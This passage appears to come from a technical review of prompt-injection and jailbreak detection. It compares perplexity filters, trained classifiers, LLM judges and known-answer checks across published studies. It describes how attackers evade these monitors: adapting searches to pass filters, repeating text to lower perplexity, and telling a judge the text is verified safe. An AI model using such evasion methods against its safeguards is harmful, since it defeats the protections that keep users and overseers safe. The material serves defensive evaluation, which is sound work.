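In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested whether GCG could find fluent attacks by changing its search to favour low perplexity as well as a successful jailbreak. The two aims conflicted. At the strongest preference for fluency that they considered usable, the attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that setting, the attacks succeeded about as often as harmful requests with no added string.

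The plain filter did worse than the windowed one because the readable request before the string lowered the perplexity of the whole prompt. The string could pass the windowed filter only if every stretch of it was fairly predictable.

Changing the length of the string helped the attacker. The table below shows averages for a filter with 10-token windows. The last column is the share of strings that would both pass the filter and work as attacks if the two outcomes were independent.

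| Length of the string | Jailbreak worked | String passed the filter | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |

Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter remained effective even against an attacker who knew how it worked, at least with the search methods of the time. They attributed this to the difficulty of searching over text, where an attacker can only swap whole tokens and cannot make the small adjustments possible in an image. They left open whether better search methods would change the result.

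### Text written by a language model

In some attack methods, a language model proposes the wording and receives feedback on how well each attempt works. The resulting text is fluent because the model mostly chooses tokens to which it assigns a high probability. If the filter's scoring model was trained on similar text, it will also give most of these tokens a high probability, so the attacker does not need to know which scoring model the filter uses.

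Attack text can be more predictable than clean text. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, adversarial passages for the general-question collection had a mean perplexity of 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1, while clean passages had a mean of 29.0. In another question collection, the two means were almost equal, at 13.1 and 13.3. Using perplexity to pick out the adversarial passage from a pair containing one adversarial and one clean passage worked 55% of the time in the first collection and 76% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. In the financial collection, a filter that flags high perplexity missed every attack, and flagging low perplexity instead would have penalised the most reliable clean passages.

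The perplexity filter that Shi and colleagues tested caught about 70% of the unreadable strings produced by beam search, but it did far worse on readable injections on Gemini 1.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught none from actor-critic and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), two methods that use a language model to write the text.

A later test on Gemini 2.0 measured how often an injection both got past the filter and made the model leak a passport number through a calendar entry. The filter again had a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each method found.

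| Method | Text | No filter | With filter | With filter, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | unreadable | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor-critic | readable | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | readable | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

Beam search succeeded 97.8% of the time, even though the filter had caught about 70% of its strings in the earlier test. The two tests used different models, tasks and measures. The detection rate was an average over many strings, while the success rate is for the best string, which is all an attacker needs. If the filter has a 75% chance of catching each string independently, at least one of ten strings will get through 94% of the time. Even a fairly high detection rate therefore offers little protection from someone who can make several attempts and find out which one worked.

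Beam search and TAP succeeded less often when they were adapted to the filter. The filter itself was no stronger, since the unadapted injections still got through. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can give the search poor feedback, causing it to miss injections that would have worked. The lower success of the unadapted actor-critic attack is harder to explain, because its text is readable and the filter had caught none of it on Gemini 1.5.

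*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports a similar contrast for jailbreaks. It removed the 20% of prompts with the highest perplexity and counted how many of the rest still worked. That left 213 GCG prompts, 61 of which worked. It also left 1,038 prompts from AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable prompts, and 419 of those worked. Removing only the top 10% left 140 working GCG prompts and 420 working AutoDAN prompts, so the stricter threshold removed more than half of the working GCG prompts but only one from AutoDAN.

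### Why repetition lowers the score

Even odd text can get a low perplexity score if it is repeated. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied malicious documents that an assistant finds when it looks up information for a user. Each document combined an injected instruction with a short string, found by automated search, that made the document rank highly for the user's question. They used GPT-2 to score 100 malicious documents and 100 clean ones from a financial collection.

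| Documents | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Clean | 46.6 |
| Malicious | 154.1 |
| Malicious, with the text repeated once | 14.4 |

Before the repetition, a filter could have separated many of the malicious documents from the clean ones. Afterwards, the malicious documents looked more ordinary than the clean ones, and further repetition lowered their perplexity even more.

Repeating a passage lowers its perplexity because, once the second copy begins, the scoring model gives a high probability to the same continuation. The second copy doubles the number of tokens but adds very little to the total surprise. If it added nothing, the average surprise per token would halve, and the perplexity would drop to its square root. The square root of 154.1 is 12.4, which is close to the 14.4 that Chang and colleagues measured.

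They conclude that perplexity filtering is fundamentally flawed, but their test supports this only for filters that average over a whole document. Repeating text makes the second copy predictable but leaves the first as unpredictable as before. A windowed filter, which they did not test, uses the highest score of any window, so it should give the document the same score with or without the repetition. A developer could also look for repeated text directly, though clean email contains plenty of it, such as quoted replies and legal footers.

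### What the filter costs an attacker

A perplexity filter stops optimised attacks that the attacker has not adapted to it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) measures how much protection remains once the attacker adapts. The paper's filter estimates each token's probability from the previous token, using counts of token pairs in a trillion-token collection instead of a neural network. It then checks windows of eight tokens against a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

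In tests of a perplexity filter on ten models, the most successful jailbreak, PRS, combined a fixed template with a string found by random search. It succeeded 89% of the time on average without the filter and never with it. GCG's success rate fell to 3% or less on every model. The filter barely affected PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request. PAIR succeeded 14% of the time without the filter and 13% with it.

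Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the filter. The random-search attack recovered to an average success rate of 82%, and GCG to 24%, compared with 28% without the filter. The adapted searches still did better than the methods that write readable text, so in these tests an attacker gained more by adapting a strong search to pass the filter than by switching to one of those weaker methods.

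The adapted text passed the filter but was still unusual. On Llama-2-7B, the perplexity of the random-search strings under the token-pair model fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold of 38,276. Under Llama 2, their median perplexity in eight-token windows fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, which is still very high. A person would probably recognise the strings as odd, but people don't read most of the text that an assistant processes.

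Boreiko and colleagues measured the attacker's extra effort by running the random-search attack on Llama-2-7B with 50 harmful requests. They compared their filter with a windowed one that uses perplexity computed by Llama 2 itself, as in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

| Filter | Adapted attack succeeded | Median computation (operations) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
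| Token pairs, windowed | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 |
| Llama 2's perplexity, windowed | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 |

Both filters prevented about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Attacking the Llama 2 filter took far more computation because the search had to run the whole model to check each candidate, whereas the token-pair filter needs only a table of counts. The strings that passed the windowed Llama 2 filter also passed a plain one.

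Boreiko and colleagues dispute the optimistic conclusion from 2023, arguing that the earlier test created a false sense of security by using weak attacks and models without safety training. In their view, the extra computation needed to attack the Llama 2 filter mostly hides the problem, since the attack succeeds just as often when the attacker does that computation. Jain and colleagues argued that requiring more computation can be worthwhile in itself, but the increase here is small in absolute terms. A modern data-centre GPU can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations would take it about four minutes. That would not deter an attacker who can reuse the resulting string against many mailboxes.

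A stricter threshold gives more protection but flags more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues set the token-pair filter to reject 5% of ordinary text, the adapted attack could hardly succeed more than 25% of the time against Llama-2-7B. Even the looser threshold caused many false alarms in some other languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of a set of requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese.

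The token-pair filter handles repetition better than a neural scoring model does. It scores each token using only the one before it, so a second copy of a passage gets almost exactly the same score as the first. Repeating the text would therefore not lower the text's average score.

The filter creates these difficulties for attackers who start with a search over arbitrary tokens. The search by Al-Lawati and colleagues produced much more fluent text with at most 11% more computation, because a language model generated every candidate. Someone who writes the sentence in the newsletter by hand doesn't need a search, and the filter adds no work.

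## How do trained classifiers recognise injections, and do their scores carry over to new data?

The sentence in the newsletter gets past a perplexity filter, but a trained classifier could catch it because it learns from texts that people have labelled as attacks, however ordinary their wording. However, the classifier may instead learn to detect a feature that just happens to appear alongside the attacks in its training data, such as a common word or a file format. It will then do well on tests built from similar data and badly on other text.

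### From a text encoder to a detector

Most injection classifiers start from an encoder, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a continuation. The usual choice is a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa with about 184 million parameters. Developers add a small layer that turns the numbers into two values, $z_0$ for clean and $z_1$ for contaminated. The detector's score is

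$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. To fine-tune the model, developers run labelled texts through it and adjust its weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. A contaminated text adds a penalty of 0.1 if the model scores it 0.9, and 4.6 if the model scores it 0.01. The default threshold is normally 0.5.

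Li and Liu published the full training process and data for a detector now known as PIGuard in *InjecGuard* (2024). They collected 61,089 clean texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Few of the injections came in formats such as tables or log files, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more in 17 formats. They then trained DeBERTa on the whole collection in three passes. The detector checks a text in about 15 milliseconds.

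These encoders usually accept at most 512 tokens, so the 500-token newsletter only just fits. Developers can truncate longer texts, as the sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* does, but then the detector cannot find an injection near the end of a long report. Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scoring them all. As with a perplexity filter's windows, long documents then raise more false alarms, and a boundary can cut an injection in two.

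### What the best-known classifiers count as an attack

Meta released Prompt Guard 1 in 2024. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the classifier labels text as benign, injection or jailbreak. "Injection" covers any out-of-place command that seems to address a language model, and "jailbreak" covers explicit attempts to override the model's instructions. For emails and web pages, Meta suggests adding the injection and jailbreak probabilities.

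Prompt Guard 1 detected 99.5% of injections from the datasets used to train it, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.8%. On injections from an outside collection, it detected 71.4% at 1% FPR. Jacob and colleagues found that it detected 12.8% on their PromptShield benchmark at about the same FPR, although they counted only the injection label.

In 2025 Meta replaced Prompt Guard 1 with Prompt Guard 2, which comes in 86M- and 22M-parameter versions. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* explains that Meta dropped the injection label because it was too broad to be useful. The new models label a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The sentence in the newsletter just asks for a link, so Prompt Guard 2 would be working as intended if it let the sentence through. On a private set of jailbreaks, the larger model caught 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with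 21.2% for Prompt Guard 1.

Protect AI, a security company, reports 99.93% accuracy for its detector, ProtectAI v2, on held-out data from its training collection. On 20,000 prompts from other datasets, accuracy was 95.25%, and the detector caught 99.7% of the attacks. It handles only English and isn't meant to detect jailbreaks.

Jacob and colleagues built their own detector, also called PromptShield, by fine-tuning models of several sizes on the same 20,000 texts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version achieved the 94.8% detection rate at 1% FPR mentioned earlier, while the DeBERTa version caught 43.2% of injections. When trained on only 1,000 texts, the Llama model caught 62.0%. The best earlier detector in the comparison, PIGuard, caught 20.4%.

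Jacob and colleagues tried to keep their detector from succeeding by memorising phrases, so they introduced the injected tasks in the test set with none of the phrases they had used for this in the training set. But most of the test attacks followed the same few patterns as the training attacks, such as context-ignoring and fake completion. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test set, which they acknowledge was a mistake.

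### Asking a general model to judge the text

A developer can also skip the training and ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) describes open-source toolkits that use each method. LLM Guard and Vigil use trained classifiers, while Rebuff prompts an OpenAI model to act as a judge. If the developer can see the judge's token probabilities, they can use the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the start of its answer as a score.

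An LLM judge needs no labelled data and can take the user's request into account, but it is slow. Li and Liu found that GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds per text, about 500 times as long as PIGuard, and its average accuracy was only two percentage points higher.

The results also depend heavily on how the developer words the judge prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four versions on Llama-3.1-8B. Detection of injections in documents and other outside data ranged from 11% at an FPR of 1.4% to 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. In the version with 93% detection, Fomin told the model to act as a security analyst. With that prompt, the model also flagged 91% of the clean emails from BIPIA, a benchmark that plants injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

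An attacker can address a judge directly because the judge follows instructions. In *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), adding a note to the judge that the text was verified as safe raised the share of injections it missed from 71% to 81%.

### Over-defence

Li and Liu use the term over-defence for a detector's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. For example, ProtectAI v2 labels a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an injection, and the model's attention weights are concentrated on the word "ignore". The same tendency could cause a detector to flag an email asking the recipient to ignore an earlier invoice.

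Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure over-defence. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in clean text, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed unsuitable words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of the words, and people checked them.

The table shows results at the detectors' normal settings. LakeraGuard is a commercial detector, and LlamaGuard 3 is Meta's general filter for harmful content.

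| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Other clean texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| LakeraGuard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| PIGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |

Prompt Guard 1 did so badly partly because the test doesn't suit it. Meta intended its injection label for text from third parties. The label covers instructions to a model, and many harmless prompts are such instructions. LlamaGuard 3, by contrast, hardly ever flags harmless text, but it misses most attacks. Even PIGuard flagged about one in seven ordinary clean texts, far too many for an email filter.

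PIGuard's lower over-defence comes from an extra training step. Li and Liu ran an early version of the detector on each token in its vocabulary separately. No single token can be an injection, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts from combinations of those tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these texts added to the training data. The share of NotInject texts flagged fell from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks caught rose from 76% to 77%. An existing method for reducing such biases did about as well on NotInject but lowered the share of attacks caught to 66%.

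NotInject may overstate this improvement. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training texts and the test texts from the same instructions, so they probably have more in common than trigger words.

### Other shortcuts in the training data

A classifier can also learn to recognise the dataset a text comes from. Fomin tested this with 18 datasets, some of which contain only attacks and some only clean text. If every text in a collection of company emails is clean, a classifier can label them correctly just by recognising their style.

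Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models, a method covered later, and tested them in two ways. The usual test uses held-out texts from the same datasets as the training texts. The stricter test uses a whole dataset that was left out of training. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random clean text. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one, and across four models the drop was 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

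Another classifier could tell which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time, so the shortcut was available. Fomin does not claim that the shortcut explains the whole drop, because removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the result.

### Fifteen detectors on the outputs of an agent's tools

Fomin's main results are for classifiers built for the experiment. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), Zhuowen Liu, who did not work on DataSentinel or *InjecGuard*, tested fifteen detectors that developers can download, along with two general models used as judges. Liu examined whether benchmark scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent, a model that completes tasks by calling tools. The detector screens what each tool returns, which is often a list or database record instead of prose.

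Liu collected tool outputs with no planted attacks from two simulated environments. AgentDojo gives an agent tasks involving email, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

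Liu planted attacks in the environments, repeated the same calls and labelled an output contaminated if it differed from the clean version. Liu compared outputs instead of simply searching for the attack text because AgentDojo reformats long strings, and Liu's first attempt wrongly labelled many attacks clean. AgentDojo comes with its own attacks, but τ-bench has none, so Liu took attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and added them to product names, which an outside seller could write. Liu also tested the detectors on BIPIA.

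The table lists all fifteen detectors and both judges, sorted by detection on AgentDojo. The middle columns show the share of clean outputs flagged at the default threshold and the share of AgentDojo tasks with at least one flagged output. The last three columns show detection at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Clean outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Clean outputs flagged, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
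|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
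| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
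| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A detector's false positive rate understates how often it disrupts an agent, because one flagged output can stop a whole task. AgentDojo tasks have about 3.5 outputs each, so a detector that flags 30.1% of clean outputs independently will stop about 71% of tasks. This is close to the 69.1% that Liu found for ProtectAI v2. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a bank's message confirming a new password.

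Tests on prose would not have revealed this problem, because ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails and 0.5% of web pages. A developer who tested it only on emails might have thought it suitable for an assistant that also reads calendars and bank records.

Ranking detectors by false-positive rate gave similar orders on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. For false-positive rates it was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both benchmarks. For detection rates it was 0.28 between the same two benchmarks and 0.01, no better than chance, between BIPIA and AgentDojo. With only fifteen detectors, none of the correlations between detection rates was statistically significant.

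PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, more than any other detector, but it did much worse on AgentDojo, where many clean outputs scored as high as the attacks. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of the clean outputs. With the threshold raised to pass 99% of clean outputs, it caught only 2.1% of the injections.

The exact detection rates deserve some caution. Liu set each threshold on the same clean outputs used in the test, which favours the detectors. AgentDojo had 585 of these outputs, so the 1% threshold depends on about six of them, and the Llama judge's 55.3% therefore has a 95% confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

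### Format and type of attack

Many of PIGuard's false positives came from the format of the outputs. AgentDojo's records label each value with a key, such as "message". When Liu removed the keys, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection at the default threshold. Even without the keys, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of injections when the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate.

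Sheltron, a small detector designed for agents, lets the developer label where a text comes from. Labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. When Liu also gave it the user's request, a use its documentation doesn't describe, the rate rose to 69.7%.

Detection rates on BIPIA also depended on the injected task. Many of its attacks inject a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. Other attacks change the answer to the user's own request, for example by reversing its text. Sheltron caught 87% of these, but the Qwen judge caught only 1%. The newsletter's sentence is closest to this second kind, because it adds something to the summary.

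The judge's prompt may partly explain that 1%. It asked about unrequested actions and tasks, and told the judge not to flag ordinary requests between people. Liu tried only one prompt. Results changed a lot with the prompt in Fomin's test, so a different prompt might have produced quite different figures here.

### What the training data explain

Liu could examine the training data of only two detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs. PIGuard's data included 1,116 full texts from BIPIA, such as emails and tables, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found no test attacks in PIGuard's data. But the two halves come from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts both into the same kinds of text. PIGuard detected 97.9% of attacks when both halves were used and 95.1% with the test half alone.

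A second comparison tests whether training on an attack's wording helps a classifier find the attack in new surroundings. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. In τ-bench outputs with an attack in a product name, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on the wording had no apparent benefit, but only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, so the comparison cannot rule out a modest one.

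Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no attacks from AgentDojo, InjecAgent or BIPIA in the five datasets of planted injections used to train it, but those datasets did contain injections inside documents and tool responses, much like those in the agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, and that this resemblance matters more than whether the detector has seen the attack strings.

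The conclusion fits the two detectors Liu examined, but other results in the table fit it less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on inputs from agents, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 had no such training, according to its documentation, and caught 60.9% or 69.4%, depending on its size. AgentDojo's attacks openly tell the model to drop its instructions, which is what Prompt Guard 2 looks for. Liu gives a similar explanation for Prismor, whose developers trained it on short prompts. Scores can therefore depend on how closely the wording of the attack, as well as the text around it, resembles the training data. The search for overlaps also found only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrases.

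Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy synthetic records. Real tools return messier pages and longer documents, and format alone can greatly change the number of false positives. Liu chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and a different placement might have favoured other detectors. All the attacks were static, so the detection rates are upper bounds. Liu expects the broad pattern to carry over to real agents, but not the exact percentages.

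### Confident misses

If a detector gave a middling score to an attack it can't clearly classify, the application could still ask the user what to do. *Confidently Wrong*, a June 2026 study by Biswas, tested whether ProtectAI v2, both Prompt Guard 2 models and a Qwen2.5-7B judge give such scores.

For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of clean prompts in a standard collection, then applied it to other kinds of text. The table shows the share of attacks missed. In the last row, a false positive rate above 1% means the threshold was too low for documents.

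| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections typed as prompts | 55% | 53% | 84% | 31% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% | 47% |
| Instructions in documents to encode, reverse or translate text | 69% | 69% | 97% | 81% |
| Clean documents flagged | 40% | 15% | 3% | 0.1% |

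The detectors were very confident when they missed an attack, with missed attacks scoring 0.01 or lower on average for every combination of detector and attack type that had enough misses to measure. Biswas treats this as the main result, but the thresholds nearly guarantee it for the three classifiers. To flag only 1% of clean prompts, Biswas had to set their thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so its score had to be close to zero.

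The average score of all attacks, caught and missed, is more informative. For scams in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's average was 0.09, so at most 19% of them can have scored above the default threshold of 0.5. The model caught 78% only because its threshold was 0.004. For instructions to encode, reverse or translate text, the average was 0.003. An application that asked the user about middling scores would rarely ask about these attacks.

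A standard calibration check can miss this problem. It groups texts by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of texts that are attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on scams in documents, the error was only 0.062. However, only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so a detector that scored every text zero would have had an error of 0.072. On the attacks alone, the model's error was 0.907.

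Many of the missed attacks worked when tested on a language model. Biswas gave the injected documents to Qwen2.5-7B to summarise, and it followed 41% of the injections. The rate was similar for injections that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had missed (44%) and those it had caught (37%). Of the injections that Qwen followed, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had missed 60% and ProtectAI v2 had missed 64%.

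Biswas also looked for the cause by scoring the same instructions alone and inside documents. ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 alone but 0.07 inside a document. The extra length did not cause the drop, since the average was 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary text around the instructions but 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding. An ordinary newsletter may therefore make an injected sentence harder for ProtectAI v2 to detect. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored such instructions close to zero with or without a document, which is consistent with its narrow definition of an attack.

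A new threshold would help some of these detectors much more than others. The Qwen judge missed 81% of injected instructions to encode, reverse or translate text, but its AUC was 0.91. It usually scored contaminated documents above clean ones, so a lower threshold would catch more attacks, and its false positive rate was only 0.1%, which leaves room for more false positives. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.42 on the same documents, meaning it scored clean documents above contaminated ones more often than not.

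## How does a known-answer check detect an injection?

A known-answer check tests how a text affects a language model, whereas a trained classifier has to recognise an attack from the text itself. The check gives the model a trivial task along with the text. If the model fails the task, it may have followed an instruction in the text instead. The method needs no examples of attacks, so it could in principle catch a fluent injection in wording that nobody has seen before.

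### The check, step by step

Suppose the assistant is about to process the supplier's newsletter. The application first does the following:

1. It draws a random string, the secret key, such as RKVTQMB.
2. It puts the key into a detection instruction. The usual wording is "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text".
3. It appends the newsletter and sends everything to the detection model.
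4. It searches the model's answer for the key. If the key is there, the newsletter passes. If not, the application flags it.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, write the rule formally. Let $g$ be the detection model, $k$ the key and $s_d(k)$ the detection instruction that contains it. For a text $x$,

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \text{contaminated} & \text{if } k \notin g(s_d(k) \,\|\, x) \\ \text{clean} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

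If the newsletter is clean, the model's only instruction is the one about the key, so it answers RKVTQMB and the newsletter passes. If the newsletter contains the sentence about the link, the model receives two instructions. If it follows the second and writes a short summary of the newsletter with the attacker's link at the end, the key is missing and the application flags the newsletter. This doesn't require identifying the injected sentence or the attacker's goal.

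The defender wants the detection model to follow an attacker's instructions, so the model should have no tools and no access to private data. The application can discard the model's answer after searching it for the key.

The rule gives a yes or no, not a score, so a developer who gets too many false alarms can't raise a threshold the way they could with a perplexity filter or a classifier. They have to change the detection model or the wording of the instruction.

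### Why the key is random

An attacker who knew the key could pass the check by having the model include it in its answer. With seven capital letters there are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, possible keys, so a single guess is almost certain to be wrong. The rule accepts the key anywhere in the answer, which allows many guesses at once, but even an answer of 10,000 random letters contains only 9,994 overlapping seven-letter strings, giving the attacker about one chance in 800,000. The defender can also limit the length of the answer. Drawing a new key for every text is safest, since a fixed key is useless once it leaks.

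A random key is also unlikely to appear in the model's output by accident. If the key were "invoice", a model that followed the injection and summarised the newsletter might well use the word, and the contaminated newsletter would pass the check.

### What has to be true for the check to work

Choudhary and colleagues split the method's premise into two parts. When the text is contaminated, the detection model should fail to return the key, and it should follow the injected instruction instead. The application observes only whether the key is returned, and takes a missing key as a sign that the model followed an injected instruction.

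Both can hold only if the two instructions lead to different answers. The method therefore assumes that a model which follows an injected instruction will not also return the key. This is reasonable for most existing attacks, which were not designed with a key in mind, but Choudhary and colleagues showed that an attacker who takes the key into account can violate the assumption. The sentence in the newsletter is a borderline case even without such an attacker. It asks the model to add a link to its answer, not replace the answer, so the model might return both the key and the link.

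### From a tweet to a benchmark

Yohei Nakajima proposed an "injection test" on Twitter in 2022, soon after the name "prompt injection" appeared. That December, *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), a post for the security company NCC Group, described the test as a preflight check and added the random string. Selvi's example used a 36-character identifier and a message telling the model to cheer for Spain's football team. The model's answer contained the cheer but not the identifier, so the check rejected the message.

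Selvi also warned that attackers might find text that does nothing during the preflight check but takes over the real prompt, and recommended combining the check with other defences.

Liu and colleagues named the method and first stated it formally in their 2023 benchmark, published at USENIX Security in 2024. They used seven random characters as the key. They also told the model to ignore the text that followed, which Selvi's version had not done. This instruction helps the model return the key when the text is clean, but makes an injection less likely to succeed during the check.

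### Canary tokens, and the cost of a check

A canary token is also a random string, which the developer adds to the application's own prompt. The token should never appear in the output, and LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models, explains that an attack may be under way if it does. A known-answer check instead raises an alarm when its string is missing from the output.

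Canary tokens are mainly used to detect leaks, such as when an attack makes the model print its developer's confidential instructions. Rebuff uses them this way, and after a leak it stores a numerical representation of the incoming prompt to recognise similar attacks later. Vigil provides them for detecting both leaks and goal hijacking, in which an attack replaces the model's task. A leak check would miss the link in the newsletter example, because the summary contains nothing from the developer's prompt. It would also miss a leak in which the model encoded or translated the token.

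A known-answer check runs before the backend model acts on the text and requires one extra model call per text. Searching the backend model's output for a canary token takes almost no computation, but it happens after the model has acted on the text. In a known-answer check, the detection model has to process the whole text but should write only a few tokens. DataSentinel, which also makes one call, took about 1.6 seconds per text in Liu and colleagues' tests. That is roughly 100 times as long as the classifier PIGuard took in Li and Liu's tests and a fifth as long as GPT-4o took as a judge, although these figures come from separate experiments.

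An assistant that checks twelve emails separately needs twelve calls before it can start on the summary. It could check them all in one call, but if the key were missing, it couldn't tell which email was the cause.

### How an injection can fail to displace the key

In the 2023 benchmark, the check used GPT-4 without fine-tuning and had the best balance of errors among the five detectors tested. When Liu and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 directly whether it would let a text through to a chatbot, the model caught every combined attack but rejected between 15% and 93% of clean texts, depending on the task. Another method flags a text if the backend model's answer has the wrong form for the target task. It missed every attack on summarisation, because almost any text could be a summary.

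The known-answer check missed between 0% and 12% of combined attacks, depending on the target task, but it missed a much larger share of some of the simpler attacks. The table shows the share it missed when the injected task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

| Target task | Plain | Escape character | Context-ignoring | Fake completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate sentences | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
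| Correcting grammar | 53% | 0% | 76% | 86% |
| Detecting hate speech | 2% | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 3% | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| Judging sentiment | 13% | 0% | 77% | 13% |
| Detecting spam | 0% | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| Summarising | 29% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

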